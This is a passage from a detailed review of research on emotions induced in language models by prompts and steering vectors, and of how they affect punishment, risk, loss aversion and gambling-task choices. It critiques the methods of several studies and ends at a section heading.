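People punished more as the split became more unfair. When punishment was free, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 went from almost never punishing to almost always punishing after a single point moved from Player 2 to Player 1. Liu and colleagues think the models apply a learned rule that unfairness deserves punishment. The models may have taken part of that rule from their instructions, which described giving exactly 15 as possibly fair and other splits as "not absolutely fair". People read similar instructions and still judged unfairness by degree, so the wording cannot fully explain the models' behavior. Repeating the experiment without that sentence would show how much it affected the results.

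The models' responses to cost varied more than the paper's summary suggests. DeepSeek-V3 hardly responded to cost, and GPT-3.5 punished slight unfairness more often when punishment was expensive. But o3-mini's punishment of a 16:14 split fell by 64 percentage points as the cost rose from 0 to 9, compared with 30 for people. It was clearly less sensitive than people only for more unfair splits. The stakes also differed. A point was worth 0.01 yuan to the human participants, so even the most expensive punishment cost them less than a tenth of a yuan, but they still responded to cost. The models often ignored larger costs, which their instructions gave in imaginary dollars.

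In most of the models, punishment rates varied too little between simulated participants, even though each participant had a different profile. The standard deviation was 21 percentage points for people, 18 for o3-mini, 11 for DeepSeek-R1, 5 for GPT-3.5 and 3 for DeepSeek-V3.

### What the emotion ratings predict

People felt slightly worse after unfair splits than after fair ones, with an average valence of −4 compared with 11. The difference was much larger for most of the models. Valence fell from 31 to −30 in o3-mini, from 58 to −22 in DeepSeek-V3 and from 19 to −52 in DeepSeek-R1. GPT-3.5's valence ratings were strongly negative for both kinds of split. The models' arousal ratings were also higher than people's. The paper's title calls this outrage, but the same valence and arousal ratings could describe fear.

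In people and in all four models, more negative ratings went with more punishment. The table gives the correlation between valence and punishment for unfair splits, with cost held constant, and a score for how closely each model's overall pattern of ratings and choices resembles people's. The last four columns show how much each factor contributed to predicting the choices.

| | Correlation of valence with punishment | Similarity to people | Unfairness | Cost | Valence | Arousal |
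|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | – | 34% | 31% | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | 0.31 | 54% | 28% | 14% | 4% |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 0.75 | 9% | 27% | 43% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 0.63 | 37% | 11% | 32% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 0.62 | 16% | 21% | 41% | 22% |

Liu and colleagues got the weights by training an algorithm to predict each group's choices from the four factors, then using a method called SHAP to calculate how much each factor contributed to each prediction. The algorithm predicted people's choices with 77% accuracy and the models' with 88% to 99%. The weights suggest that the reasoning models relied mainly on emotion, whereas people relied more on fairness and cost.

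However, a factor can help predict a choice without causing it. Unfairness and valence carry much of the same information, because participants rated their valence in response to the unfairness. If o3-mini gives every unfair split a negative rating, the algorithm can predict its punishments from the rating alone, and the split adds little to the prediction. The 9% weight on unfairness is therefore not evidence that unfairness had no effect on o3-mini's choices.

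The profiles influenced these results too. Without them, cost became the most important single factor for o3-mini, at 44%, compared with 41% for valence and arousal combined. The paper's main claim, that models put emotion before cost, therefore did not hold for o3-mini without profiles or for GPT-3.5 even with them. The similarity scores also fell to about zero, probably because they depend on whether a participant who reacts strongly in one round also does so in others. Without profiles, runs of the same model differ only by chance.

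Liu and colleagues also used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of unfairness on punishment passes through emotion, measured as reported valence. In people, making an unfair split worse by one standard deviation raised the probability of punishment by 2.8 percentage points through valence. This effect was larger than in people only for o3-mini, at 7.8 points. It was 1.8 points for DeepSeek-R1 and at most 0.5 for the other two models.

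As punishment became more expensive, the effect through emotion fell from 3.6 to 2.0 points in people but rose from 3.9 to 11.7 in o3-mini. The researchers take this to mean that simulated emotion overrides cost when the two conflict. A simpler explanation is that o3-mini punished at least 99% of unfair splits when punishment was free, so its emotion ratings had almost no variation to explain. At higher costs it accepted some unfair splits, and its ratings could help predict which ones.

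The ratings measured slightly different things in people and models. People rated their reaction to the split before they saw the cost of punishment. The models received the split, the cost and the request for ratings in one prompt, and gave both sets of ratings and the choice in a single line. For all the models except o3-mini, valence after seeing the split was lower when punishment cost more, whereas people's valence hardly changed. These models' apparent reaction to unfairness was therefore partly a reaction to the cost of punishing it.

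The ratings after the choice raise a similar doubt. Liu and colleagues report that valence ratings improved more after punishing than after accepting, both in people and in most models. The difference was only 0.7 points on a 200-point scale in people, but about 32 points in DeepSeek-R1. The larger difference looks more like what a story about the satisfaction of justice would describe than what people actually reported.

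### Asking about feelings changes the choice

Correlations cannot show that emotion caused the punishment, so Liu and colleagues ran the game again without the ratings. The simulated participants played the same 60 rounds but reported only their choices. Punishment was more common when the researchers asked for ratings. In the main analysis, the request multiplied the odds of punishing by about 2 in people and o3-mini, 5 in DeepSeek-R1, 11 in DeepSeek-V3 and 169 in GPT-3.5. (*Prompted to Feel, Primed to Punish*, an earlier version of the paper, reports this effect for only two of the models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.)

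There is much less human evidence. Seventy-six people played five rounds without ratings, ten with ratings and five more without. They punished more in the rounds with ratings, by a modest 0.29 standard deviations, and punishment stayed above its original level afterwards. Since everyone followed the same order, they might have grown less tolerant as the game went on. To check this, a second group of 66 people did a maths task in place of the ratings. They worked out two simple sums and clicked the point on a grid using the answers as coordinates. The grid was the same kind that the first group used to rate emotions. The second group's punishment rate did not change significantly.

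The maths task makes it less likely that clicking on a grid, or playing more rounds, explains the result in people. The p-value of 0.0004 for the direct comparison between the groups overstates the evidence, because the test appears to treat 1,420 choices by 142 people as if each came from a different person. Other research on people may conflict with the result. Liu and colleagues cite Philippsen and colleagues (2023) to support the idea that making emotions explicit strengthens their influence, but that paper's title says that communicating emotions reduces punishment and that expressing them privately does not.

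No model did the maths task, which is a serious gap because a model's answer depends on everything it has already written. After "valence = −60", punishment is a more natural continuation than acceptance, as revenge is after an angry complaint in a novel. The written number could therefore increase punishment without any internal state resembling anger. An association learned from the training text would produce the same result, although Liu and colleagues argue that their experiment rules this out.

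The prompt also included an example answer with a valence of −33, then a decision to punish, then a valence of +24, which is the pattern the researchers predicted. The version without ratings also used punishment as its example, so the example choice alone cannot explain the difference. But only the version with ratings showed a bad feeling leading to punishment and then to a better feeling. Human volunteers who saw such an example might well guess the hypothesis.

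Even an unemotional question might have affected the models. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) studied eight small and medium-sized open models in conversation. It used trained probes, which are directions in a model's internal activity, to track four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Asking a model to rate one of these states shifted the matching probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that continued normally. A question about the length of the model's last reply shifted the reading just as much. The model's rating also corresponded much more closely to the probe's reading after the question than to its reading before.

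Martorell and Bianchi's results also give some support to Liu and colleagues' interpretation. When they steered models along the probes, the ratings usually changed in the expected direction, so the ratings seem to draw on internal representations of emotion. But a rating was often more closely associated with the probe for a different state than with the probe for its own state. They did not study anger or test whether the shift affects later decisions. Their work mainly shows why studies of models need an unemotional comparison, such as a maths task.

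The differences between the four models also count against the emotional explanation. If asking for emotion ratings works by making emotion influence the choice, the effect should be largest in models where emotion and choice are most closely linked. Yet the effect was smallest in o3-mini, which had the strongest correlation between valence and punishment, and largest in GPT-3.5, which had the weakest. In a second analysis, the effect was larger in DeepSeek-V3 than in GPT-3.5, but still smallest in o3-mini. This is only indirect evidence, because the models also differed in how often they punished without being asked about their feelings.

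A model's reports and choices may also depend on different internal processes. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), researchers extracted directions from models' internal activity during risky choices. Steering along these directions generally had no more effect on the models' answers to personality and risk questionnaires than steering along control directions. If the same is true of punishment, a model's valence rating may reveal little about why it punished.

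The experiment shows that asking a model for emotion ratings can change what it does next, but not that an emotion-like state causes the change. The model may instead be acting consistently with the rating it wrote. To test this, researchers could insert a rating of either −60 or +60 into the model's reply, keep everything else identical and let the model choose. If the inserted number changed the choice, consistency would be enough to explain much of the effect. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, so researchers could also measure its anger vector just before the choice and test whether reducing it lowers punishment while the written rating stays the same.

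### Do models grow up?

Liu and colleagues propose that language models develop much as children do. Young children tend to react to unfairness in an emotional, all-or-nothing way and learn to weigh the costs as they grow older. In the proposed sequence, GPT-3.5 responds weakly to emotion and responds to cost in the wrong direction, DeepSeek-V3 responds to emotion but largely ignores cost, and the reasoning models respond to both.

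Four models are too few to establish a sequence, and these four were not released in the proposed order. OpenAI released o3-mini, supposedly among the most mature, in January 2025, two months before the version of DeepSeek-V3 in the study. The models also come from two companies and differ in size and training, so they are not stages in the development of one model, as ages are for a child. A better test would follow one model through successive stages of training, and give children the same game instead of relying on earlier studies of them.

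Whether the reasoning models are closer to people also depends on the measure of distance. Liu and colleagues plotted each participant's reliance on emotion against their reliance on cost. By their preferred measure, which accounts for variation among participants, o3-mini was closest to people and DeepSeek-R1 was second, but by straight-line distance DeepSeek-V3 was closest. There are good reasons to account for variation, but a developmental trend should not depend so much on the choice of measure.

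The people used as the human standard are a narrow group too. The main sample consisted of native Chinese speakers with an average age under 24, and the follow-up recruited people aged 18 to 30, mostly students or graduates. Willingness to punish varies between societies, as do offers in the Ultimatum Game. Each profile included the person's home city and scores, which makes the comparison fairer than one with an unrelated human average, but it still cannot establish what a mature response to unfairness looks like.

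Other research casts doubt on whether reasoning restrains emotion. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* reports that letting small models reason before choosing made them more sensitive to induced emotion. Longer reasoning was associated with more changed choices, perhaps because an early bias could grow with each step. Similarly, after DeepSeek-R1 punished in the punishment game, its reasoning in the next round contained more negative emotional language, which predicted more punishment. People did not escalate in this way.

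### Newer models

All four models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication with models released in 2026. The closest newer work, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), uses games in which players contribute to a common pot and can pay to punish one another. Models tended to punish players who had contributed more, although a 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors instead. The option to punish slightly reduced contributions. The paper describes this as a secondary result that needs replication.

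*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude used costly punishment sparingly and scored somewhat higher for it, while agents based on Google's Gemini punished too much and lost resources. These results suggest that not all language models punish as severely as the four in Liu and colleagues' study, though neither result concerns emotion. A replication should therefore include several current models from different developers. It should also leave out the sentence about which splits are fair, replace the example answer with one that doesn't link bad feelings to punishment, and give the maths task to the models as well as to people.

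## Risk, loss, delay and blame under induced emotion

The punishment game didn't show whether emotion changed the models' choices or the models just acted consistently with the ratings they had written down. Comparing a prompt that names an emotion with a vector that produces the same emotion without naming it gives a better idea of the effect of the words themselves. Tak and colleagues made this comparison on twelve tasks, most adapted from experiments on people.

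Their prompts told the model to pretend to be a human feeling the emotion and listed things that person might express, such as not feeling safe and wanting to hide. An adverb set the emotion's strength, from "very low" to "very high". To steer the model, they added an emotion vector to its activity at every token it generated, including its reasoning. Both methods build on work by many of the same researchers. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues tried several ways of giving four models emotions and personality traits, and found prompting consistently effective.

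Most of the results come from Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba that can answer with or without reasoning first. The researchers also tested the larger Qwen3-8B, two Llama 3.1 models, and two versions of Olmo3-7B, one reasoning and one ordinary.

### Consistent preferences

Before inducing any emotion, Tak and colleagues checked whether the models had consistent preferences. Economists usually require four conditions for this. A person should be able to compare any two options (completeness), and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C (transitivity). When choosing between $20 and a gamble that pays either $30 or $10, they should switch to the gamble once the chance of winning $30 reaches a certain level, and not switch back as it rises further (continuity). Mixing the same extra outcome into both options should not reverse their preference (independence). Someone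 who meets all four conditions chooses as if they had given each outcome a number, called its utility, and picked the option with the highest average utility.

The tests follow these definitions closely. In the completeness test, the model chose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then chose again with the options in the opposite order. In the continuity test, the chance of winning $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. To pass the independence test, a model that preferred $30 to $20 also had to prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases.

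Reasoning models passed more of these tests than other models. Inducing an emotion lowered the scores, and stronger steering lowered them further. However, the prompts for continuity and independence told the model to maximize its money. Passing those tests requires following that instruction and doing the arithmetic, so it is weak evidence of what the model would prefer without the instruction.

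Consistency can also make a model a worse stand-in for people, who often break these rules. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same risky choices to 20 models and 360 people. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an imaginary player who always maximizes expected value, compared with 0.14 for people. No leading model came close to people. Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaved like the models without reasoning, was the best match at 0.42. Ge and colleagues compared related open models and traced the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. They had picked gambles where people's choices depart far from expected value, so 0.14 probably understates how closely people follow it in general.

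### A formula for risk

Someone who turns down a 10% chance of $100 in favour of a sure $5 gives up $5 of expected value. They might do so because extra money matters less to them the more they win, because a 10% chance feels smaller than it is, or because they dislike gambling whatever the odds. Tak and colleagues fitted a formula that separates these explanations:

P(gamble) = σ(τ·ΔU + b)

ΔU = w(p)·G^ρ − S^ρ

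w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

As before, p is the probability of winning G, and S is the sure amount. ΔU is how much more the gamble is worth to the chooser than the sure amount. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. τ measures how closely choices follow ΔU, and b is a general liking for gambles, or a dislike if negative. The exponent ρ describes how the value of money grows with the amount. If ρ is below 1, the second $50 is worth less than the first. The weighting function w(p) is the weight the chooser gives to a probability of p. If α and β are both 1, the weight equals the probability. An α below 1 exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones, and a β above 1 makes the chooser more pessimistic at every probability.

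With ρ, α and β all at 1, the example gives ΔU = 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5. If τ is 0.5 and b is 0, the chance of gambling is σ(2.5), or 92%. Lowering ρ to 0.8 reduces ΔU to 0.36 and the chance of gambling to 54%. Raising β to 2 instead turns the 10% probability into a weight of 1%, so the gamble is worth $1, less than the sure $5. If only b changes, to −5, the chance of gambling falls to 8%, although the chooser values the money and judges the odds as in the original example.

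Losses need a second formula. The model could accept or reject a coin flip that won G or lost L, and the researchers fitted

P(accept) = σ(c₀ + c₁G + c₂L),

where c₂ is normally negative because larger losses put people off. The chance of accepting is 50% when

G = −c₀/c₁ + λL, with λ = −c₂/c₁.

On a graph of gains against losses, this is a straight line whose slope, λ, measures loss aversion. The other term, −c₀/c₁, is a fixed amount added to the gain a chooser requires, whatever the size of the loss. If that amount is $3 and λ is 1, the chooser would want a possible gain of $13 before risking $10, and $8 before risking $5.

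### Fear by prompt and fear by steering

With no induced emotion, Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode mostly followed expected value. Its ρ was close to 1, it weighted probabilities as stated, and its λ was about 1, half the usual human figure.

A fear prompt made the model stop gambling almost entirely. The model also rejected every coin flip, which made λ impossible to estimate. Even a prompt for "mild" fear could bring gambling close to zero. Steering towards fear had a more gradual effect. As the steering got stronger, ρ fell from about 0.95 to 0.8 and λ rose from about 1 to 1.5, but the model still gambled more often when the gamble was better. Steering too strongly made its choices less sensitive to the payoffs.

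Tak and colleagues conclude that prompts have extreme effects that are hard to adjust, while steering has smaller effects that look more like human psychology but are less reliable. The narrow range of payoffs may make the prompts' effects look more extreme than they are. Every gamble had an expected value within 15% of the sure amount, so none was as attractive as a 10% chance of $100 against a sure $5. Someone with a ρ of 0.8 who always took the option they valued more would accept fewer than one in ten of these gambles. In the coin flips, the gains and losses likewise all lay between $5 and $14. The best offer was to win $14 or lose $5, so anyone with a λ above 2.8 would reject them all, and a person with an ordinary λ of 2 would accept only six of the 100 combinations. Adding a few very generous gambles would show whether the frightened model was only being cautious or had stopped responding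 to the payoffs.

The model's written reasoning is better evidence that it was behaving oddly. In one moral question, option A saved one life for certain, while option B had a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. B saves more lives either way, so even a frightened person would have no reason to avoid it. Qwen3-4B, prompted with fear, calculated that B would save 3.5 lives on average. It then chose A, reasoning that it had been told to pretend to be afraid and that a frightened person would want certainty.

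A similar case involved anger. When asked to choose between $20 and $30 after an anger prompt, the model wrote that it might be too angry to care about money and answered that it was indifferent. Under anger steering, it wrote irritably that the question might be a trick or a test of whether it was a child, then chose the $30.

Tak and colleagues compare this difference to an old debate about how people understand one another. One side holds that people apply a theory of how minds work, such as "frightened people avoid risks", and the other that they put themselves in the other person's position and see how they would react. A prompted model seems to apply a theory, treating the emotion as a fact about the character it is playing and working out what should follow. With steering, the emotion seems to affect the reasoning without serving as a premise. If that is right, an emotion prompt mostly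 tests the model's theory of emotion, as the wording of earlier studies had suggested.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that steering simulates an emotional state, but a steered model's reasoning can also look more confused than emotional. When Qwen3-8B, steered towards fear, had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, it wrote "I'm shaking", took this back, and began treating the question as asking which option was worse. It then repeated itself at length before answering $100 today. One would expect the same answer from a frightened person, but it is hard to attribute the choice to fear when the model had misread the question. The steering strength was within the range the researchers had chosen to balance effectiveness and text quality.

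*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a fear vector can have an effect specific to fear. The study used a model that classifies buildings as safe or unsafe from photographs taken after an earthquake. Without intervention, the model flagged only 27.0% of the unsafe buildings. Adding a fear vector, computed from emotional photographs with no damaged buildings in them, raised this to 75.7%. Random vectors of the same size and a happiness vector had no significant effect.

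Zhou also distinguished between how much evidence the model needs before it calls a building unsafe and how well it can tell safe buildings from unsafe ones, as the gambling formula does with b and τ. Fear greatly lowered the amount of evidence needed and made the model somewhat worse at telling the buildings apart. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 10 of the 28 buildings that were not in the unsafe category, having flagged none before. A nervous inspector might plausibly do the same, but the test covered only 65 buildings, and the task has a correct answer, unlike a preference between a gamble and a sure sum.

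### The other tasks

The table compares Qwen3-4B, in reasoning mode, with the human findings that Tak and colleagues used as their standard.

| Task | Effect of emotion in people | Result in Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Known or unknown odds | Sadness makes people less averse to unknown odds | Steering matched; the prompt had a modest effect in the opposite direction |
| Selling and buying prices | Sadness lowers selling prices and raises buying prices; disgust lowers both | Selling prices were below buying prices even without emotion; mixed effects |
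| Money now or later | Sadness makes people more impatient | Hard to interpret, because the model responded to delay the wrong way round |
| Judging an accusation | Anger increases reliance on stereotypes, sadness reduces it | No reliable effect |
| Persuasion | Sad arguments work better on sad people, angry arguments on angry people | Little sign of this; more support under sadness than anger for both kinds |
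| Moral condemnation | Disgust makes people harsher, though researchers dispute this | Matched |
| Legal blame | Anger increases blame and punishment | Matched |
| Ultimatum Game | Sadness and disgust make people reject more unfair offers | Matched |
| Dictator Game | Sadness makes people give more | Matched |
| Welfare | Sadness increases support for aid, anger reduces it | The prompt had no consistent effect; steering raised support under both emotions |

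The model did best on tasks with a simple choice or rating and a well-known emotional effect. But emotion can shift the model's answers in the same direction as people's for several reasons, and some of these matches are less impressive than they look.

**Unknown odds.** Models chose between an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls and an urn with an unknown mixture. People tend to prefer the known urn, but Qwen3-4B preferred it far more strongly than people do. Steering it towards sadness weakened this preference, especially when the prize was large. Sadness has the same effect in people, but the steering could also have weakened the preference just by making the model's choices more random, which would move them towards 50%. Sadness steering also weakened the preference in the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B, while Qwen3-8B behaved erratically. The ordinary version of Olmo3-7B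 at first seemed to have no preference, but the researchers then noticed that it was mostly choosing by the order in which the urns appeared.

**Ownership.** All the models reversed the endowment effect, giving a lower price to sell an item they owned than to buy it. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average prices for small items such as a mug and an umbrella.

| Induced emotion | Selling price | Buying price |
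|---|---|---|
| None | $5.17 | $7.89 |
| Sadness, by prompt | $4.45 | $7.44 |
| Sadness, by steering | $5.21 | $9.95 |
| Disgust, by prompt | $3.18 | $4.82 |
| Disgust, by steering | $4.12 | $10.14 |

The model set selling prices below buying prices regardless of emotion. Sad people in the highlighter experiment did the same, so a researcher who looked only at the sad version of the model would have seen a close match with people that the induced sadness did not cause. Only disgust induced by prompt moved both prices away from the model's neutral prices in the same directions as in people. Sadness induced by prompt lowered the selling price, as it does in people, but also lowered the buying price. Sadness induced by steering raised the buying price but left the selling price about the same.

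Tak and colleagues tried to find out why the model's selling price was lower than its buying price, the reverse of the usual human pattern. They tested whether the model assumed that anyone selling a new mug wanted to get rid of it. They told it either that the seller did want to get rid of the item, or that the item was an unexpected gift and somebody else had asked to buy it. With no induced emotion, the model asked for $3.84 in the first case and $4.13 in the second, both well below its buying price of $7.89. The researchers suggest that developers have trained models to be so helpful that they ask for a fair price instead of a good one. That would explain the low selling price, but not why steering with disgust makes the model willing to pay $10.14.

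**Delay.** The model chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, for example $11 today or $25 in a week. The researchers fitted

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r),

where d is the length of the wait and r is the premium for waiting, about 127% in this example. A sensible chooser has a negative b₁ and a positive b₂, so a longer wait needs a bigger premium. For Qwen3-4B, a longer wait needed a smaller one. Sadness did not reliably correct this, and it makes little sense to ask whether sadness made the model more impatient when the model did not treat waiting as a cost. Qwen3-8B did treat it as a cost, with or without reasoning, so it would be a better choice for studying impatience.

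**Stereotypes and persuasion.** In one story, a professor accuses a student of adding a passage to an exam after getting it back. The model was given two facts supporting each side, plus a hint about the student's character, such as being on academic probation, and rated how likely the student was to be guilty. Inducing anger or sadness did not reliably change how much the hint affected the rating. Tak and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that anger is supposed to make people think less carefully, but a reasoning model reasons at length with or without induced anger. The other is that safety training may have made models less likely to rely on such hints. The second seems more likely, because they found little evidence of the effect in any of the model families, including models that do not reason before answering.

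The persuasion task gave the model a proposal, such as a 1% rise in a city's sales tax, with reasons that were either sad (old people without heating) or infuriating (fraud and mismanagement). With people, matching the message to their emotion matters mainly for those who enjoy thinking hard. Others are more easily persuaded when sad, whatever the message. Despite its long reasoning, Qwen3-4B resembled the second group, as did most of the other models. This was one of the study's most consistent findings.

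**Condemnation and blame.** Disgust made the model harsher about acts such as cooking and eating a dog killed by a car. Anger made it harsher about wrongdoing such as a salesman hiding a defect in a used car. In both tasks, the model rated its agreement with statements like "The person should be blamed", and agreeing always meant a harsher judgement. A model that agreed more with every statement under induced emotion would have produced the same results. The researchers varied the order of the answers, which does not rule this out, but adding statements such as "The person did nothing wrong" would.

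**Fairness and giving.** The researchers offered the model less than half of a sum between $5 and $15 in the Ultimatum Game, and it rejected more of these offers when sad or disgusted. They compared its behavior with a human study in which disgusted people rejected more offers, but Mozikov and colleagues used a study in which disgusted people accepted more. Whether the model's response to disgust is human-like therefore depends on which study is right. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned the game's emotional effects from their training text, since the game is so well known.

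Sadness induced by either prompting or steering made reasoning models give more in the Dictator Game, as it is thought to do in people. The effect was weaker and less consistent in models that did not reason first. In an earlier study by Mozikov and colleagues, sadness made GPT-3.5 give less. These changes are relative to each model's own neutral behaviour, which may differ from people's. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado found that reasoning models cooperated less and did less to enforce norms than other models in six economic games. Sadness could therefore make a reasoning model more generous, as it would a person, but still leave it less generous than most people.

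**Welfare.** Angry people tend to offer less help to someone in need, and sad people more. Steering the model toward either emotion raised its support for aid, and several other models also became more generous when angry. The researchers suggest that the anger vector may have captured moral outrage on the needy person's behalf. Vectors in general have this weakness, because a vector for "anger" averages over many kinds of anger, and people's choices can depend on who they are angry with.

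### How big is a human-sized effect?

To compare tasks that use different scales, Tak and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g. This is the difference between the emotional and neutral averages, divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. Across all the tasks, prompts shifted Qwen3-4B's behaviour in the same direction as people's more strongly than steering did. Prompts look better by this measure, although they produced the least humanlike behaviour in the gambling tasks. The researchers warn that a model that refuses every gamble gets a large g in the correct direction.

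These values of g are also hard to compare with human ones. In an experiment on people, the standard deviation reflects how much individuals differ. But the researchers set the models to pick the most likely word every time, so the same prompt always gets the same answer, and the only variation comes from differences between questions and their wording. A g of 0.5 would therefore mean half a standard deviation across questions, not across people. The changes in ρ and λ are easier to interpret because they describe the choices directly. Fear shifts λ in the expected direction, but a model under induced fear, with a λ of 1.5, is still less loss-averse than people who are not frightened, whose λ is about 2.

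### Why reasoning makes emotion matter more

Reasoning before answering made the models both more consistent and more sensitive to induced emotion. The gambling results suggest how both can be true. Without reasoning, the models' choices often had little to do with the payoffs. They chose a gamble worth 15% more than the sure amount hardly more often than one worth 15% less, and some models became more willing to accept a coin flip as the possible loss grew. When they reasoned first, they calculated the expected value and acted on it.

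Reasoning therefore gives the prompt more influence over the answer, including any instruction to be afraid. That instruction may have little effect when a model answers at once, but when models reason, their written reasoning states that they are supposed to be afraid and that frightened people avoid risk, and they choose accordingly. In judgments of legal blame, anger steering tended to increase punishment when the models reasoned, but without reasoning the effect disappeared or reversed in some models.

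Steering gives the model no instruction to reason about, but it can still change the reasoning the model writes. Tak and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B only during its reasoning, not during its final answer. The results were broadly similar to those from steering throughout, so much of the effect seems to come from changes in the reasoning. Something similar may have happened with the earthquake photographs, which the model first examined and then used to make a decision. Zhou found that steering only the first stage reproduced 94.4% of the effect.

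Reasoning may amplify the effect of any steering, emotional or not. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* measured how far steering moved models' choices in seven kinds of game, as a share of the largest possible change. Reasoning increased the movement in 18 of 23 models. In Qwen3-4B, emotion vectors moved choices by 0.239 with reasoning and 0.158 without it. Random vectors moved them by nearly the same amounts, 0.245 and 0.162. These figures suggest that Qwen3-4B's reasoning amplified steering in general, though the paper presents the increase as an amplification of emotion.

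The same study scored how far the choices moved in the direction that human experiments would predict. For Qwen3-4B the score was 0.014 with reasoning and 0.018 without, on a scale where random movement would score about 0. The emotion vectors changed many choices, but about as often in the wrong direction as in the right one. This is much less encouraging than the results from Tak and colleagues for the same small model. The two studies used different games and computed their vectors from different texts, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Because the results disagree, steering results on a handful of tasks should not be trusted until someone has repeated them with random vectors for comparison.

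Reasoning does not always make emotion matter more. When Mozikov and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was angry, asking it to reason step by step removed the effect on how much it gave. When a model reasons, it can act out the emotion or treat it as irrelevant. Which it does probably depends on its training and on whether the prompt sounds like a request to play a part. The prompts in *Sparks of Rationality* explicitly asked the model to pretend.

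### Beyond one small model

Qwen3-4B is tiny by current standards, with about four billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and even its close relatives behaved differently. The contrast between extreme prompts and gentle steering also doesn't hold for every model. Olmo3-7B often responded weakly or inconsistently to emotion prompts but strongly to steering. In its reasoning version, prompts sometimes separated frightened from neutral choices more cleanly than steering did.

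Induced emotion might affect the most capable models less, since it generally affected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5. But these models might also play a frightened person more thoroughly when asked to. Running the gambling tasks on several leading models, with a few gambles generous enough to tempt almost anyone, would help to show whether the all-or-nothing response to a fear prompt is specific to small models. The test would need many questions, and predictions fixed in advance. Joshi, Sharma and colleagues warn in *Sticks and Stones* that claims about how language models behave often rest on fewer than 50 observations per condition, with no hypotheses specified beforehand.

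## Learning from repeated choices under induced emotion

Most of these tasks were one-off choices, with the odds or amounts written in the prompt. In life, people usually have to learn from outcomes, and emotion can affect how many options they try, how strongly they react to a loss and how soon they settle into a habit. Even a small early effect changes what a person experiences next, and so what they choose later, which can't be seen in a single choice. Coda-Forno and colleagues' slot machine task did involve learning, but each game ended after ten turns.

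### Four decks of cards

The Iowa Gambling Task is a classic test of this kind of learning. Bechara and colleagues introduced it in 1994 to study patients with damage to part of the front of the brain, who often make bad decisions despite normal intelligence. The player starts with a $2,000 loan and draws 100 cards from four decks without knowing what they contain. Every card pays money, and some also carry a penalty.

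| Deck | Gain per draw | Penalties | Average result of ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent, smaller | −$250 |
| B | $100 | Rare, large | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Frequent, smaller | +$250 |
| D | $50 | Rare, large | +$250 |

Decks A and B look better until the penalties start. The net score is the number of draws from the good decks (C and D) minus the number from the bad ones (A and B), so moving one draw from a bad deck to a good one raises the score by 2. A player with 60 good draws and 40 bad ones scores 60 − 40 = +20 and makes an average profit of 60 × $25 − 40 × $25 = $500. Researchers also score each block of 20 draws separately.

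*In the winning mood* (de Vries, Holland and Witteman, 2008) reports the human result that researchers have tried to reproduce in models. In one experiment, 52 students watched a funny clip from *The Muppet Show* or a sad one from *Schindler's List*, then played. In the second block (draws 21 to 40), the happy group averaged 6.17 and the sad group 1.43. A computerized version with 32 students gave 3.55 and −1.71. De Vries and colleagues think that players at this stage have a gut feeling about the decks but cannot yet explain it, and that happy people trust such feelings more. When they pooled these experiments with a survey of 53 students' everyday moods, mood was related to the score only in the second block.

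### Checking the scenes

Ho and colleagues gave language models the task after an imagined scene that avoided naming the emotion. They began with six small open models, which wrote scenes for anger, anxiety, sadness and happiness, with 40 runs per emotion. A model then rated each scene's valence from −1 to +1 and its arousal from 0 to 1.

They used three measures to judge the scenes. Strength is the distance from a neutral point with a valence of 0 and an arousal of 0.5. For example, a scene with a valence of −0.6 and an arousal of 0.9 has a strength of √(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.72. Concentration is how tightly the ratings for one emotion cluster, measured by their average distance from the cluster's centre. Separation is the smallest distance between any scene for one emotion and any scene for another.

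| Emotion | Strength (higher is better) | Spread (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.761 | 0.132 |
| Anxiety | 0.724 | 0.150 |
| Sadness | 0.516 | 0.183 |
| Happiness | 0.849 | 0.210 |

Anger was strong and had the smallest spread, so the researchers concentrated on it. The separation between anger and sadness was 0.30 in Qwen3-4B, 0.20 in Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, and 0.10 in Qwen2.5-7B. It was zero in Gemma3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, and the researchers dropped both models.

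That may have been the wrong reason to drop Gemma. Models prompted separately to name the emotion in each scene identified all of Gemma's correctly. They made the most mistakes (7.5%) on scenes by gpt-oss-20b, which stayed in the study. Separation depends on the two closest scenes, so one odd rating can reduce it to zero.

A more serious problem is that the rating prompt asked for the emotion expressed in the text, "not your own emotion". The ratings therefore test the experimental materials, as the odd-one-out judgements of film clips did, and are not a manipulation check. Nobody measured whether anything like anger was present in the model when it began to draw cards.

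### Three ways to play

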